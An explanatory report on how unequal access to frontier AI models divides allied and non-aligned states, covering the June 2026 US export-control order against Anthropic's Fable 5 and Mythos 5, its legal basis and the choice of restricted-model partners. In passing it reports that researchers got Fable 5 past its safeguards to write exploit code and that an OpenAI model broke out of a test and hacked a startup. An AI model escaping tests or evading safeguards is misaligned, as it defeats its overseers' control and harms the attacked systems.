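# Unequal access to frontier AI models and the division between allied and non-aligned states

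## What access to a frontier model means

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Companies, hospitals, banks and armies use such models to write software, read documents and find security flaws. In late 2026 the strongest ones come from a handful of American firms, so a ministry in Oslo or Jakarta that wants one needs an American company willing to sell and a US government that does not block access. In June 2026 the US government used export controls for the first time to stop foreigners from using two frontier models, and it lifted the order within three weeks. A state can instead download a weaker model, most likely a Chinese one, or pay to develop its own. Officials and researchers disagree over whether unequal access is splitting states into a privileged group close to the United States and a dependent remainder.

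### Models, weights and chips

"Frontier" describes a model's rank among current models, so a model can lose the label without changing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critique of American policy, applies the term to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Three American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have a clear lead by that standard. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are also developing frontier models, as are DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China.

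A developer makes a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, gradually changing the numbers until the output improves. The finished numbers, called weights, are stored in a very large file that people can copy like any other. Anyone with a copy can run the model, retrain it for Danish or radiology, or train away its refusals. The developer of a closed model keeps control of the file, and customers send requests and get answers over the internet. If the model is open-weight, the developer publishes the file. Developers who do this usually keep the training data to themselves, so people who download the model can change it but could hardly recreate it from scratch.

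Even when a model's weights are free to download, the chips needed to run it cost money. Training a frontier model occupies a vast data centre for weeks or months, and every answer it gives afterwards takes more processor time and electricity. The chips and power used to produce those answers are called inference compute. A student can try a small open model on a laptop, but a large one that serves a whole health system needs racks of specialised processors. Most of these come from Nvidia, an American company whose exports the US government controls.

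The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and they trail the best closed American ones by some months. *Sovereignty by Download* (Rohozinski) recounts that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which anyone may download and adapt to any language, briefly topped the open-weight part of a widely used ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, in April 2026. By July the company was promoting a newer model, Kimi K3, at a conference in Shanghai (Lim and Wen, *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, 2026). Other countries produce far fewer models. *Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026) cites South Korean science ministry figures of 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea, though the number of models is a poor measure of their quality.

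### Three ways to have a model

Most governments rent access to frontier models. An agency opens an account and pays by the amount of text that goes in and out. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $40 per million of output. The customer can use the best model available but has no copy of it. Either the company or its government can end this access. The company can do so through its terms of service. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* lists the places from which customers may connect their software to its models, and warns that use from anywhere else can lead to a blocked account. Anthropic restricts customers by ownership as well as location. Under its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, a firm more than half owned by companies headquartered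 in a barred place, such as China, cannot be a customer wherever it operates. The government can act faster. In June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its order, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports. No ministry can move its work to another supplier in that time unless it has already prepared to do so.

An open-weight model is much harder to take away. Ukraine chose Google's Gemma as the base for its national language model, reasoning in a statement published by the Tony Blair Institute that sovereignty means owning the layer a country adapts for itself. Ukraine's copy would still run if Google went out of business, but a state can lose access to the next version. According to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, from the newsletter Consensus Drift, at least six national model projects, including Danish, Bulgarian and Polish ones, are built wholly or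 partly on models from the French company Mistral, and Meta has judged its new Muse Spark unsuitable for open release in its present form. If developers stop releasing open models, the copies that states already have will slowly become outdated. That would take months or years rather than 90 minutes, so the threat is very different, but Chatham House, the London policy institute, is right to treat reliance on DeepSeek's or Meta's open models as a possible form of dependence too.

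Building a model at home is the option that most often gives a country less independence than it appears to, although it should be the safest. Japan's Noetra project, funded by 44 companies and organisations, is developing models for robots and industry. It plans to train them on about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so, as Brookings points out, the project is still subject to American law through its chips. No one could withdraw a finished Noetra model, but Washington could delay the chips needed for its successor. Cost is also an obstacle. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion between them in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, while the European Union's tender for large AI data centres offers up to €10 billion of public money. Many buyers settle for something between a domestic model and a foreign one. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape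 of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, found that most products from the smaller companies that sell AI "sovereignty" are built on foreign technology.

The route that gives a state the best model is also the one that others can close fastest. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that states should therefore combine routes by renting top models from several suppliers and keeping weaker ones running at home in case a supplier drops out. That seems sensible for a rich country, though it means paying for both.

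### Degrees of access

Customers can get different capabilities from the same underlying model, depending on the access they are given. Anthropic offers one model to the public as Fable 5.2, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and to approved organisations as Mythos 5.2. Much of the difference lies in classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block it if it looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets them to block many harmless requests too, to leave a margin for error, and that an earlier version of Fable passed blocked requests to an older model. Public users lose little in ordinary work, but for security work their access can amount to access to a weaker model.

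Some users also get access to a model earlier than others. In April 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing let about 50 partners use a preview of Mythos to look for holes in their own software before attackers could. In early June Anthropic extended the project to India and about fifteen other countries, with security checks for each newcomer, according to Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026). Early access can be more valuable than later access, because anyone who gets the model later can't exploit holes that defenders have already fixed. The US government usually gets access before anyone else. A presidential order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme in which officials may examine a new model for up to 30 days before its release.

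Access can also mean use with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming that a suspected flaw is real. Red Team Access, for at most 75 people in an organisation, allows staged attacks on systems whose owners have agreed to them. Specialized Access, for at most 25, is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank payments. Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access with the US government. The biology safeguards stay on at all three levels.

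Holding a model's weights is fundamentally different from using it remotely, because the holder decides what the safeguards are and needs nobody's approval to keep using the model. American export law used to make the same distinction. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts that officials advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software remotely, without handing over the technology or source code, was not an export. The June order, however, treated remote use as requiring a licence.

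### Allied, non-aligned and middle powers

Here, an allied state is one that has a defence treaty with the United States, such as a NATO member, Japan or South Korea. A non-aligned state belongs to neither the American nor the Chinese camp and intends to deal with both. Kazakhstan, for example, joined both Pax Silica, the US-led group on AI supply chains, and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated, within about three weeks in mid-2026 (Chan and Tang, 2026, *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn*).

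Non-alignment predates frontier AI models by several decades. Twenty-nine Asian and African governments met at Bandung in Indonesia in 1955, and in 1961 leaders including Tito of Yugoslavia, Nehru of India and Nasser of Egypt founded the Non-Aligned Movement in Belgrade for states that would not join American or Soviet military alliances. Few of these states were strictly neutral. India flew Soviet fighter jets and imported American wheat, and many governments found that they gained more by dealing with both blocs than with one.

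A "middle power" is a state with real economic or military strength that does not lead in frontier AI. Middle powers can be allied, like Japan, or non-aligned, like India. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four strategies for such states: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with the US or China, share capacity with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries.

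A country's treaties with the United States do not by themselves determine its access to frontier AI. The June order applied to every foreign person regardless of country, so even officials from Norway, a NATO member, lost access to Fable. When NATO leaders met in Ankara in July, Washington was still deciding which allies could use the most cyber-capable models, according to Stanciuc's *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026). The United Arab Emirates has no NATO-style defence treaty with the United States, but Washington calls it a Major Defense Partner, a title previously given only to India. A rule of 10 July lets Emirati government agencies receive advanced AI chips without a licence. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), two Emirati AI companies have the same permission only until April 2027, unless by then they "become US companies",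 a phrase the rule does not define, and buyers outside the approved list still need licences.

### A health ministry checks its software

Suppose a health ministry wants a model to look for flaws in the software it runs to assign hospital beds and store patient records.

In Denmark, a NATO member, the ministry can start using a public model the same afternoon, because Anthropic requires no special approval for reviewing code or patching known problems. If the model reports a possible hole and staff want to confirm it by breaking into a test copy, the public safeguards may block them. The ministry then applies for Defense Access. It verifies its identity, describes its work and attests to certain security practices, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days. If the ministry has its own team for staged attacks on hospital networks, it can apply for Red Team Access, which takes two weeks or more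 and requires the team leader's name, proof of the team's competence and advance permission for each test. By default, Anthropic keeps records of what enrolled users do, which a ministry with patient data will want to consider.

In India the ministry fills in the same forms. The published rules list no favoured countries, and they allow government teams without specifying which governments. Any advantage for allies must lie in how reviewers judge applications or in early access, and India has had some early access too. An Indian ministry that does not want to rely on an American company can download a Kimi model and run it on its own machines, which keeps the patient data there. Such a model may be good enough for finding simple flaws. When Anthropic repeated the tests that had prompted the June order, Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. However, the flaws were not hard to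 find, and Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was arguing that Fable gave attackers nothing new.

The third ministry is in a state under US arms embargo. American export rules put such states in Country Group D:5, but AI companies draw up their own lists of the countries they serve, and the two do not match. Afghanistan has long been in the embargo group, yet OpenAI lists it as a country it serves. (It is doubtful that a ministry in Kabul could open an account, because American financial sanctions on the Taliban also apply.) Nobody can stop the ministry from downloading an open-weight model, but running it is harder. According to *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), from the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, supplying advanced American chips to any organisation with headquarters in the group requires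 a licence, even if the chips are for a data centre in a third country. The ministry has to use the chips it already owns or buy Chinese ones.

The Danish and Indian ministries differ little here, at least on paper. Both differ widely from the third, mostly in their access to accounts and chips, since all three can download the same file.

### When unequal access amounts to a division

Does unequal access to frontier models divide states into blocs? A yes needs three things to be true together.

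Whether access is unequal depends on what governments, firms and hospitals can actually use, how fully and how soon. Formal promises are a rather poor guide to this, as the NATO members found in June.

The inequality also has to have lasting consequences. Losing a fortnight is only a nuisance if it has no lasting effect on a country's economy, its defences or its dealings with other states. Much depends on the gap between the best models and cheap or open alternatives, which Winter-Levy and two co-authors (2026) call the frontier premium in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*. They expect a world of AI haves and have-nots if progress is fast and the premium is large. ORF Middle East, a research institute, argues that Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most business work. If so, exclusion from the frontier would do little harm to an ordinary firm. Stanford FSI's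 *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* says states may still want assured access to the best models for a few special capabilities. Both could well be right, in which case exclusion would do most of its damage in fields such as cyber defence, where a country with a second-best model may lose to one with the best.

The line between states with access and those without it also has to follow political alignment. This is the easiest of the three to get wrong, because America's allies are mostly rich, and rich states can afford more tokens, chips and engineers whatever their politics. AI use could therefore appear to follow alliances when it actually follows income. The fair comparison is between states of similar wealth and different alignment, or of one state before and after its politics change. Cambodia is a small example of the second kind. In February 2026 Washington took it off the arms-embargo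 list, which had carried a presumption that the US would refuse licences for controlled AI chips, though Geopolitechs' *Cambodia being removed from EAR Group D:5 and the Geopolitics in it* notes that the country remains in another restricted group. Cambodia had not suddenly become richer, and Fenwick's *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations* connects the change to closer cooperation between the two governments on defence and transnational crime.

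## How Washington can cut off foreign users

Washington is known to have barred foreigners from an AI model only once, from 12 June to 1 July 2026. The Commerce Department did it with a letter to one company, Anthropic, using export rules that it had until then applied to AI almost entirely by controlling chips. Chips are physically shipped abroad, but a foreign user of a model receives only answers. Lawyers disagree about whether the company has exported anything in that case, and no court has ruled on the question.

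### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Like their 5.2 successors, the two were the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic sold Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the public. It offered Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to organisations that already had the Mythos Preview, including Apple (MacRumors, *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model*, 2026). The June order did not cover the Preview, an earlier model from Project Glasswing.

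Fable and Mythos used the same underlying model, so only Fable's safeguards kept the public from Mythos's hacking abilities. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers helped the company attack those safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks. Anthropic did expect people to find narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour.

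Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, to write code showing how an attacker could use it. The government heard about their report. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, has said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both this account and Anthropic's, which is that a tester had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

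Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June. Lutnick told the company it needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, probably including some of the people best able to repair the safeguards.

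Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test the safeguards, lost access while it was still evaluating the models. Anthropic's older models stayed online, so customers could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8. The loss in capability was probably small for a firm drafting letters, but may have been large for a security team that had just started using Mythos 5.

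The public evidence supports Anthropic's side of the argument about the Amazon technique. When the company repeated the tests itself, all eight other models, including its cheap Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code that had caused the alarm. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, and the government published no evidence to the contrary. But the tests do not rule out other ways past the safeguards. Officials may reasonably have worried that if outsiders could get past them in one place within three days of launch, they might do so elsewhere and reach Mythos.

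Other motives may have played a part. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the government was concerned about partners with links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. The government was also feuding with Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities, which is hard to explain if those abilities were its only concern. However, the warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic with nothing obvious to gain from the shutdown, which suggests that the concern was not just a pretext.

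### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list named more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For a few days, Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, was back in use while the safer Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone. That makes sense only if the government trusted customers it had approved by name more than Anthropic's filters.

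Four days later Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the commitments Lutnick recorded in return. Anthropic would look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity.

Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. It promised government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas bearing on national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised computing capacity for government research and prompt warning of serious jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The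 scale considers how much new ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, for how many tasks, and how easily people can discover it and turn it into a real attack. Amazon's technique would presumably score low for new ability, since weaker models could do the same work.

The bargain is fragile. Its exact terms are not public, and Lutnick wrote that Commerce might bring the requirement back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". He set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. These criticisms are fair, although they come from Spencer Fane, a law firm that had represented a customer suing over the order. A foreign ministry or bank's access to Fable now depends partly on whether Anthropic keeps commitments that the customer has not seen.

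### The legal grounds for the letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice from BIS telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. It takes effect immediately, and BIS does not have to publish it or invite comments first, as it normally would with a regulation. BIS had fairly regularly sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, including Nvidia, about sales to China. Those earlier letters dealt with specific buyers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains, and often preceded wider public restrictions. The June letter covered every foreigner in the world.

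Anthropic needed a licence to send either model out of the United States, and the requirement also covered transfers between foreign countries and within a single foreign country, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. It also needed a licence to release a model to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. American citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons under these rules, so a Canadian engineer in Seattle with a green card could have used Fable 5 lawfully, but her Canadian colleague on a temporary work visa could not.

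Lutnick based all this on two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's capabilities give this concern some factual basis. Still, the rule is a strange reason to restrict a nurse in Norway, which is not one of the listed countries. The best defence is probably that spies use intermediaries, so a Russian intelligence service could open an account in Norway. But that argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost anything useful to an intelligence agency, and BIS had never used the provision so broadly.

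The second provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The objection to using it is procedural. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether his department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as they read the section to require before the department identifies a technology as emerging. If it had not, they asked what entitled it to skip those steps. They also asked whether other publicly sold models had the ability that worried the government.

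Neither provision makes clear what is being controlled. In export law, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, such as a missile or a machine tool. Lutnick did not name any item for which Fable or Mythos was necessary. The regulatory definition of technology includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording to at least 1996, long before this sort of model existed. The Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule would have put certain model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025.

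Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic might avoid export controls through an exception for published software that is already in wide circulation. This argument seems weak, because the exception requires that people can pass the software on freely, and Anthropic's customers never hold a copy of Fable to pass on. The exception fits Mythos 5 even less well, because that model has only a short list of users.

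### Whether answering a prompt exports technology

Even if the models are controlled technology, Commerce must still show that Anthropic transfers that technology when a model answers a question. This would be easy to show for the weights, but they stay on servers that Anthropic controls, and restricting them alone would hardly affect the public. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, points out that such a restriction would fall mainly on the company's own foreign employees and make it harder for American laboratories to recruit.

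For ordinary users, BIS's past guidance goes against the government. Under the regulations, a release has to reveal something about the technology itself. BIS explained in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" does not necessarily do that, and that merely potential access does not either. A Fable user sees no weights, architecture or source code. BIS's older opinions on remote software, which were still on its website at the end of June, rest on similar reasoning. A foreign engineer who runs American design software on an American server gets a finished drawing but learns little about how the program works. The comparison is imperfect, because design software does a job that its makers chose, while Mythos can write an attack that nobody at Anthropic foresaw. That difference affects how dangerous the service is, but not whether the customer has received the technology behind it.

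The government will probably respond by pointing to distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. If a Chinese laboratory can reproduce part of Claude by asking it enough questions, then access and possession start to look alike. Anthropic is badly placed to deny this because it has complained that DeepSeek and others extract its models' abilities in this way.

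Harvard Law Review answers with the example of object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it, though the work is slow and laborious. Yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make a chat with Fable one. However, the exclusion only covers foreigners who receive object code inside the United States. Sending controlled software abroad is an export in any form, so the cloud opinions are the stronger precedent for users in other countries.

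Preventing distillation is also a weak factual justification for the June order. Distillation takes an enormous number of questions, far more than the twenty a day that a translator in Lisbon might ask, so the natural remedy would be a limit on volume or a ban on rival laboratories.

Rozenshtein offers the government a more promising theory, which treats the model's output, rather than the model itself, as the controlled technology. If Mythos tells a foreign user how to build a cyberattack tool that export rules cover, its answer may be information necessary to develop a controlled item. The company has plainly released that answer to the user, so no one has to decide whether the user also received the model.

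There is some evidence that models produce controlled information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute and a specialist in the State Department's separate rules on military technology. They asked models from four leading American developers about several categories of weapons and military equipment. Each model gave information that the State Department would probably treat as controlled in at least one category. The testers used plain questions without jailbreaks, but they did not build anything to check the answers. By the same reasoning, the exporter is the company that deployed the model, and it could face civil penalties even if a user tricked the model into answering.

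This argument seems sound for a particular dangerous answer but much weaker for a ban on all answers. Most of what Fable writes for foreigners is letters, summaries and harmless code, which no one needs a licence to send abroad. Information that is already public is generally exempt too, and Anthropic maintained that the flaws in the Amazon report were already known. To justify a blanket ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed. Lutnick did not try to show this in his letter, which named the two models but did not mention outputs or the controlled items they might help someone build. The theory is also very broad. If it is right, every large American developer may already be breaking export law whenever its model gives a foreigner a dangerous answer.

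Washington has other powers, but they are no better suited to the task. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so its officials are used to treating remote access as something they can forbid. But the emergency-powers act behind those sanctions bars controls on "informational materials", which might well include a chatbot's answers. Commerce could also add a specific entry for such models to its control list, perhaps using a temporary category that it keeps for newly worrying technologies. Mayer Brown favours something like this because other developers would then know where the threshold lay. An entry would clearly define what the government was controlling, but it would not resolve the question of remote use.

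Three days after the order, before the letter was public, Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The letter makes the case look weaker, because its country-specific provision does not match its worldwide reach and it omits his best theory.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a small American company based in San Jose, sued the federal government in Washington, DC, to strike down the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. Legion makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, which it had built on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. It argued that Commerce had gone beyond the export statute and that Fable and its answers were protected informational materials. It also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion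 LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The company described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because it could not win back ground lost to competitors during a suspension.

Anthropic did not join the case and negotiated with the government over the order instead of challenging it in court. That was understandable, since talks brought its models back within three weeks and a lawsuit might have taken much longer. But it meant that the party with the best evidence and the most money never put the legal question to a judge. Legion dropped its suit once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms. Any short order could avoid a ruling in the same way, because the government may lift it before a court is ready to consider it, leaving the customer little reason to keep paying lawyers.

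Congress could settle part of the matter with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of items it controls. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. Critics of the Anthropic order see the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. It is some evidence of that but not proof, because legislators sometimes write a law merely to remove doubt. Even if the bill became law, Commerce would still have to establish that a model is a controlled item.

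A later proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals with models that escape their makers' control rather than with foreign customers, despite its name. Ted Lieu, who had signed the June letter to Lutnick, introduced it in July with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, after an OpenAI model broke out of a test and hacked a startup. According to CyberScoop, the bill would let the government's cybersecurity agency require frontier developers to install a way to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. The White House's order of 2 June on AI security expressly creates no licensing requirement, but ten days later Anthropic was subject to one.

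### Sorting users by nationality

The June order treated Britons and Japanese the same as Russians. Lutnick could have written a narrower order, since the military-intelligence provision he cited already comes with a list of countries. But an order limited to China, for example, would have added little to Anthropic's existing restrictions on users there and on Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. The people newly affected would mainly have been those such as Chinese citizens living in Paris, whom Anthropic could not reliably identify.

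An internet address gives a rough idea of where a user is, although cheap software can disguise it. A company's registration and ownership are harder to fake. Neither reveals the user's citizenship, which the deemed-export rule depends on. In Legion's case, any check on the customer would have found a Californian company with an American address, but the people using the model were Canadians in Canada.

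Business customers make the problem much larger. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a company would have to check more than logins to Anthropic's own site. A bank may have built Claude into its sales software, and a contractor in another country may use that software without knowing which model it runs on. Some systems switch to the newest model automatically. Autonomous agents also send requests, so the bank would have to work out whom each agent was acting for. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* notes that a global law firm might have to decide which lawyers within a single office may use which tools by citizenship rather than by role.

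The partial permission of 26 June avoided these difficulties by approving whole organisations, including their foreign employees. A Norwegian working for an approved American company could use Mythos 5 again, but the Norwegian government could not. Governments can manage such a list for a hundred institutions, and could add allied ministries without checking anyone's passport. The list would not work for a product like Fable 5, which Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If Washington wanted to let Danes keep such a model and shut out Russians wherever they live, someone would have to verify each user's nationality.

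Anthropic has taken a first step toward checking users' nationality. During the episode it changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply, as HSF Kramer observes. Permission to collect the data is a long way from a working system, and many customers would resent having to show a passport to use a chatbot. If companies do build such checks, Washington will be able to exempt allies from a future order and cut off foreigners without affecting Americans. In June American users lost the models too, and an American company brought the lawsuit. A cut-off that spared Americans would probably meet less resistance in the United States and could last much longer than eighteen days.

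## Who gets the restricted models

Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided on their own who could use the models they withheld from the public. They picked organisations one at a time, favouring those whose software millions of people depend on, and by early June Anthropic had partners in more than fifteen countries. The White House then began to take part in these decisions. From late June until the autumn, the newest restricted models went to American organisations first, and most users in allied countries had to wait along with everyone else.

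### The countries each company serves

People in most of the world can open an ordinary account. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of the countries they serve, and neither list follows American alliances closely. OpenAI's includes Afghanistan, and the technology site tbreak noted in September that Anthropic offers users in the United Arab Emirates both its chatbot and its commercial API, which lets firms build Claude into their own software. Both companies leave out China.

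Companies can easily get around a list of restricted countries by setting up a subsidiary elsewhere, so Anthropic also looks at who owns a customer. When it announced its ownership rule in September 2025, it argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or help the intelligence services wherever they operate. The rule counts shares held indirectly through other companies. A Singapore software firm that is 60% owned by a Chinese parent cannot be a customer, but a competitor with a 40% Chinese shareholder can. A Chinese citizen who works for a French bank can use Claude at work like her colleagues. The rule probably most affects countries that have taken a lot of Chinese investment, many of them non-aligned, because more of their phone networks and power companies have Chinese owners.

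### Project Glasswing's partners

Restricted models are much harder to get. Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) names nine of the roughly 50 organisations that joined Project Glasswing in April, including the bank JPMorganChase, the chipmaker Nvidia and the security firm CrowdStrike. All nine are headquartered in the United States. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives unrestricted use of its hacking-capable models only to security researchers, governments and companies it has vetted.

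On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water, health care and communications. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it wanted organisations whose code an attacker could use to cause a catastrophe. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many write software that other organisations, including governments, rely on.

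That criterion favours big economies even if Anthropic ignores politics. Norway's grid operator serves fewer than six million people and would probably fall short. Samsung, which sells phones on every continent, easily qualifies, and 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, lists it among the new partners, along with NATO. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was reportedly due to join too, though The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* adds that the two sides were still negotiating terms.

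Anthropic did not publish a full list of countries. The Financial Times named fourteen, which TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Eight of these are in NATO, and Australia, Japan and South Korea have defence treaties with the United States. Washington suspended its treaty obligations to New Zealand in the 1980s in a dispute over nuclear-armed ships. Switzerland is neutral and India is non-aligned.

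Alliance fits eleven of the fourteen countries, but the absence of other allies weakens the pattern. Britain, Poland, Norway and Turkey are all in NATO and are not among the fourteen, although the list is incomplete. The most useful comparison is probably between India and the Philippines, which are both far poorer than the other countries named. India is on the list although it has no defence treaty with the United States, while the Philippines has one and is not listed. India also has an enormous software industry and more than a billion people who depend on its infrastructure, so critical infrastructure and commercial weight explain this pair better than alliance does, though one pair of countries is thin evidence.

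It is hard to tell whether companies were given access for their commercial weight or their role in critical infrastructure, because a firm whose code reaches 100 million people is nearly always a large potential customer too. CNBC noted in July that the AI companies' early users had often included their major business clients. New Zealand's inclusion suggests that market size was not the only factor. No country in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia is among those named.

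The US government's reported worry about a South Korean telecoms partner suggests that links to China could count against an organisation even in an allied country. Anthropic had also worked with the government on the June expansion, so the list may already reflect some of its preferences.

### The White House joins the choice

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the same day that Anthropic announced its expansion. Officials had been moving in this direction for some weeks. In May the government signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models, adding to its 2024 arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

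The order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a staged release for some models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, designs secret tests of how well a model can hack. If a model does well enough, the agency's director designates it a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then let the government use it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. The public gets access after the partners, so members of the public and foreign companies that are not partners could wait much longer than a month.

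Trump ordered agencies to help American operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get these models where appropriate. He did not mention allied governments or foreign companies. Officials can therefore admit a German hospital as a trusted partner without breaking the order, but the hospital cannot use the order to demand admission.

The hospital also could not find out how to qualify. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, objects that the government has published no criteria for trusted partners. It also objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models cross it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The group proposes that independent federally funded research centres check the tests, and that the national standards institute publish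 criteria based on what an organisation does. These criteria would help foreign applicants only if the government also agreed to consider organisations outside the United States.

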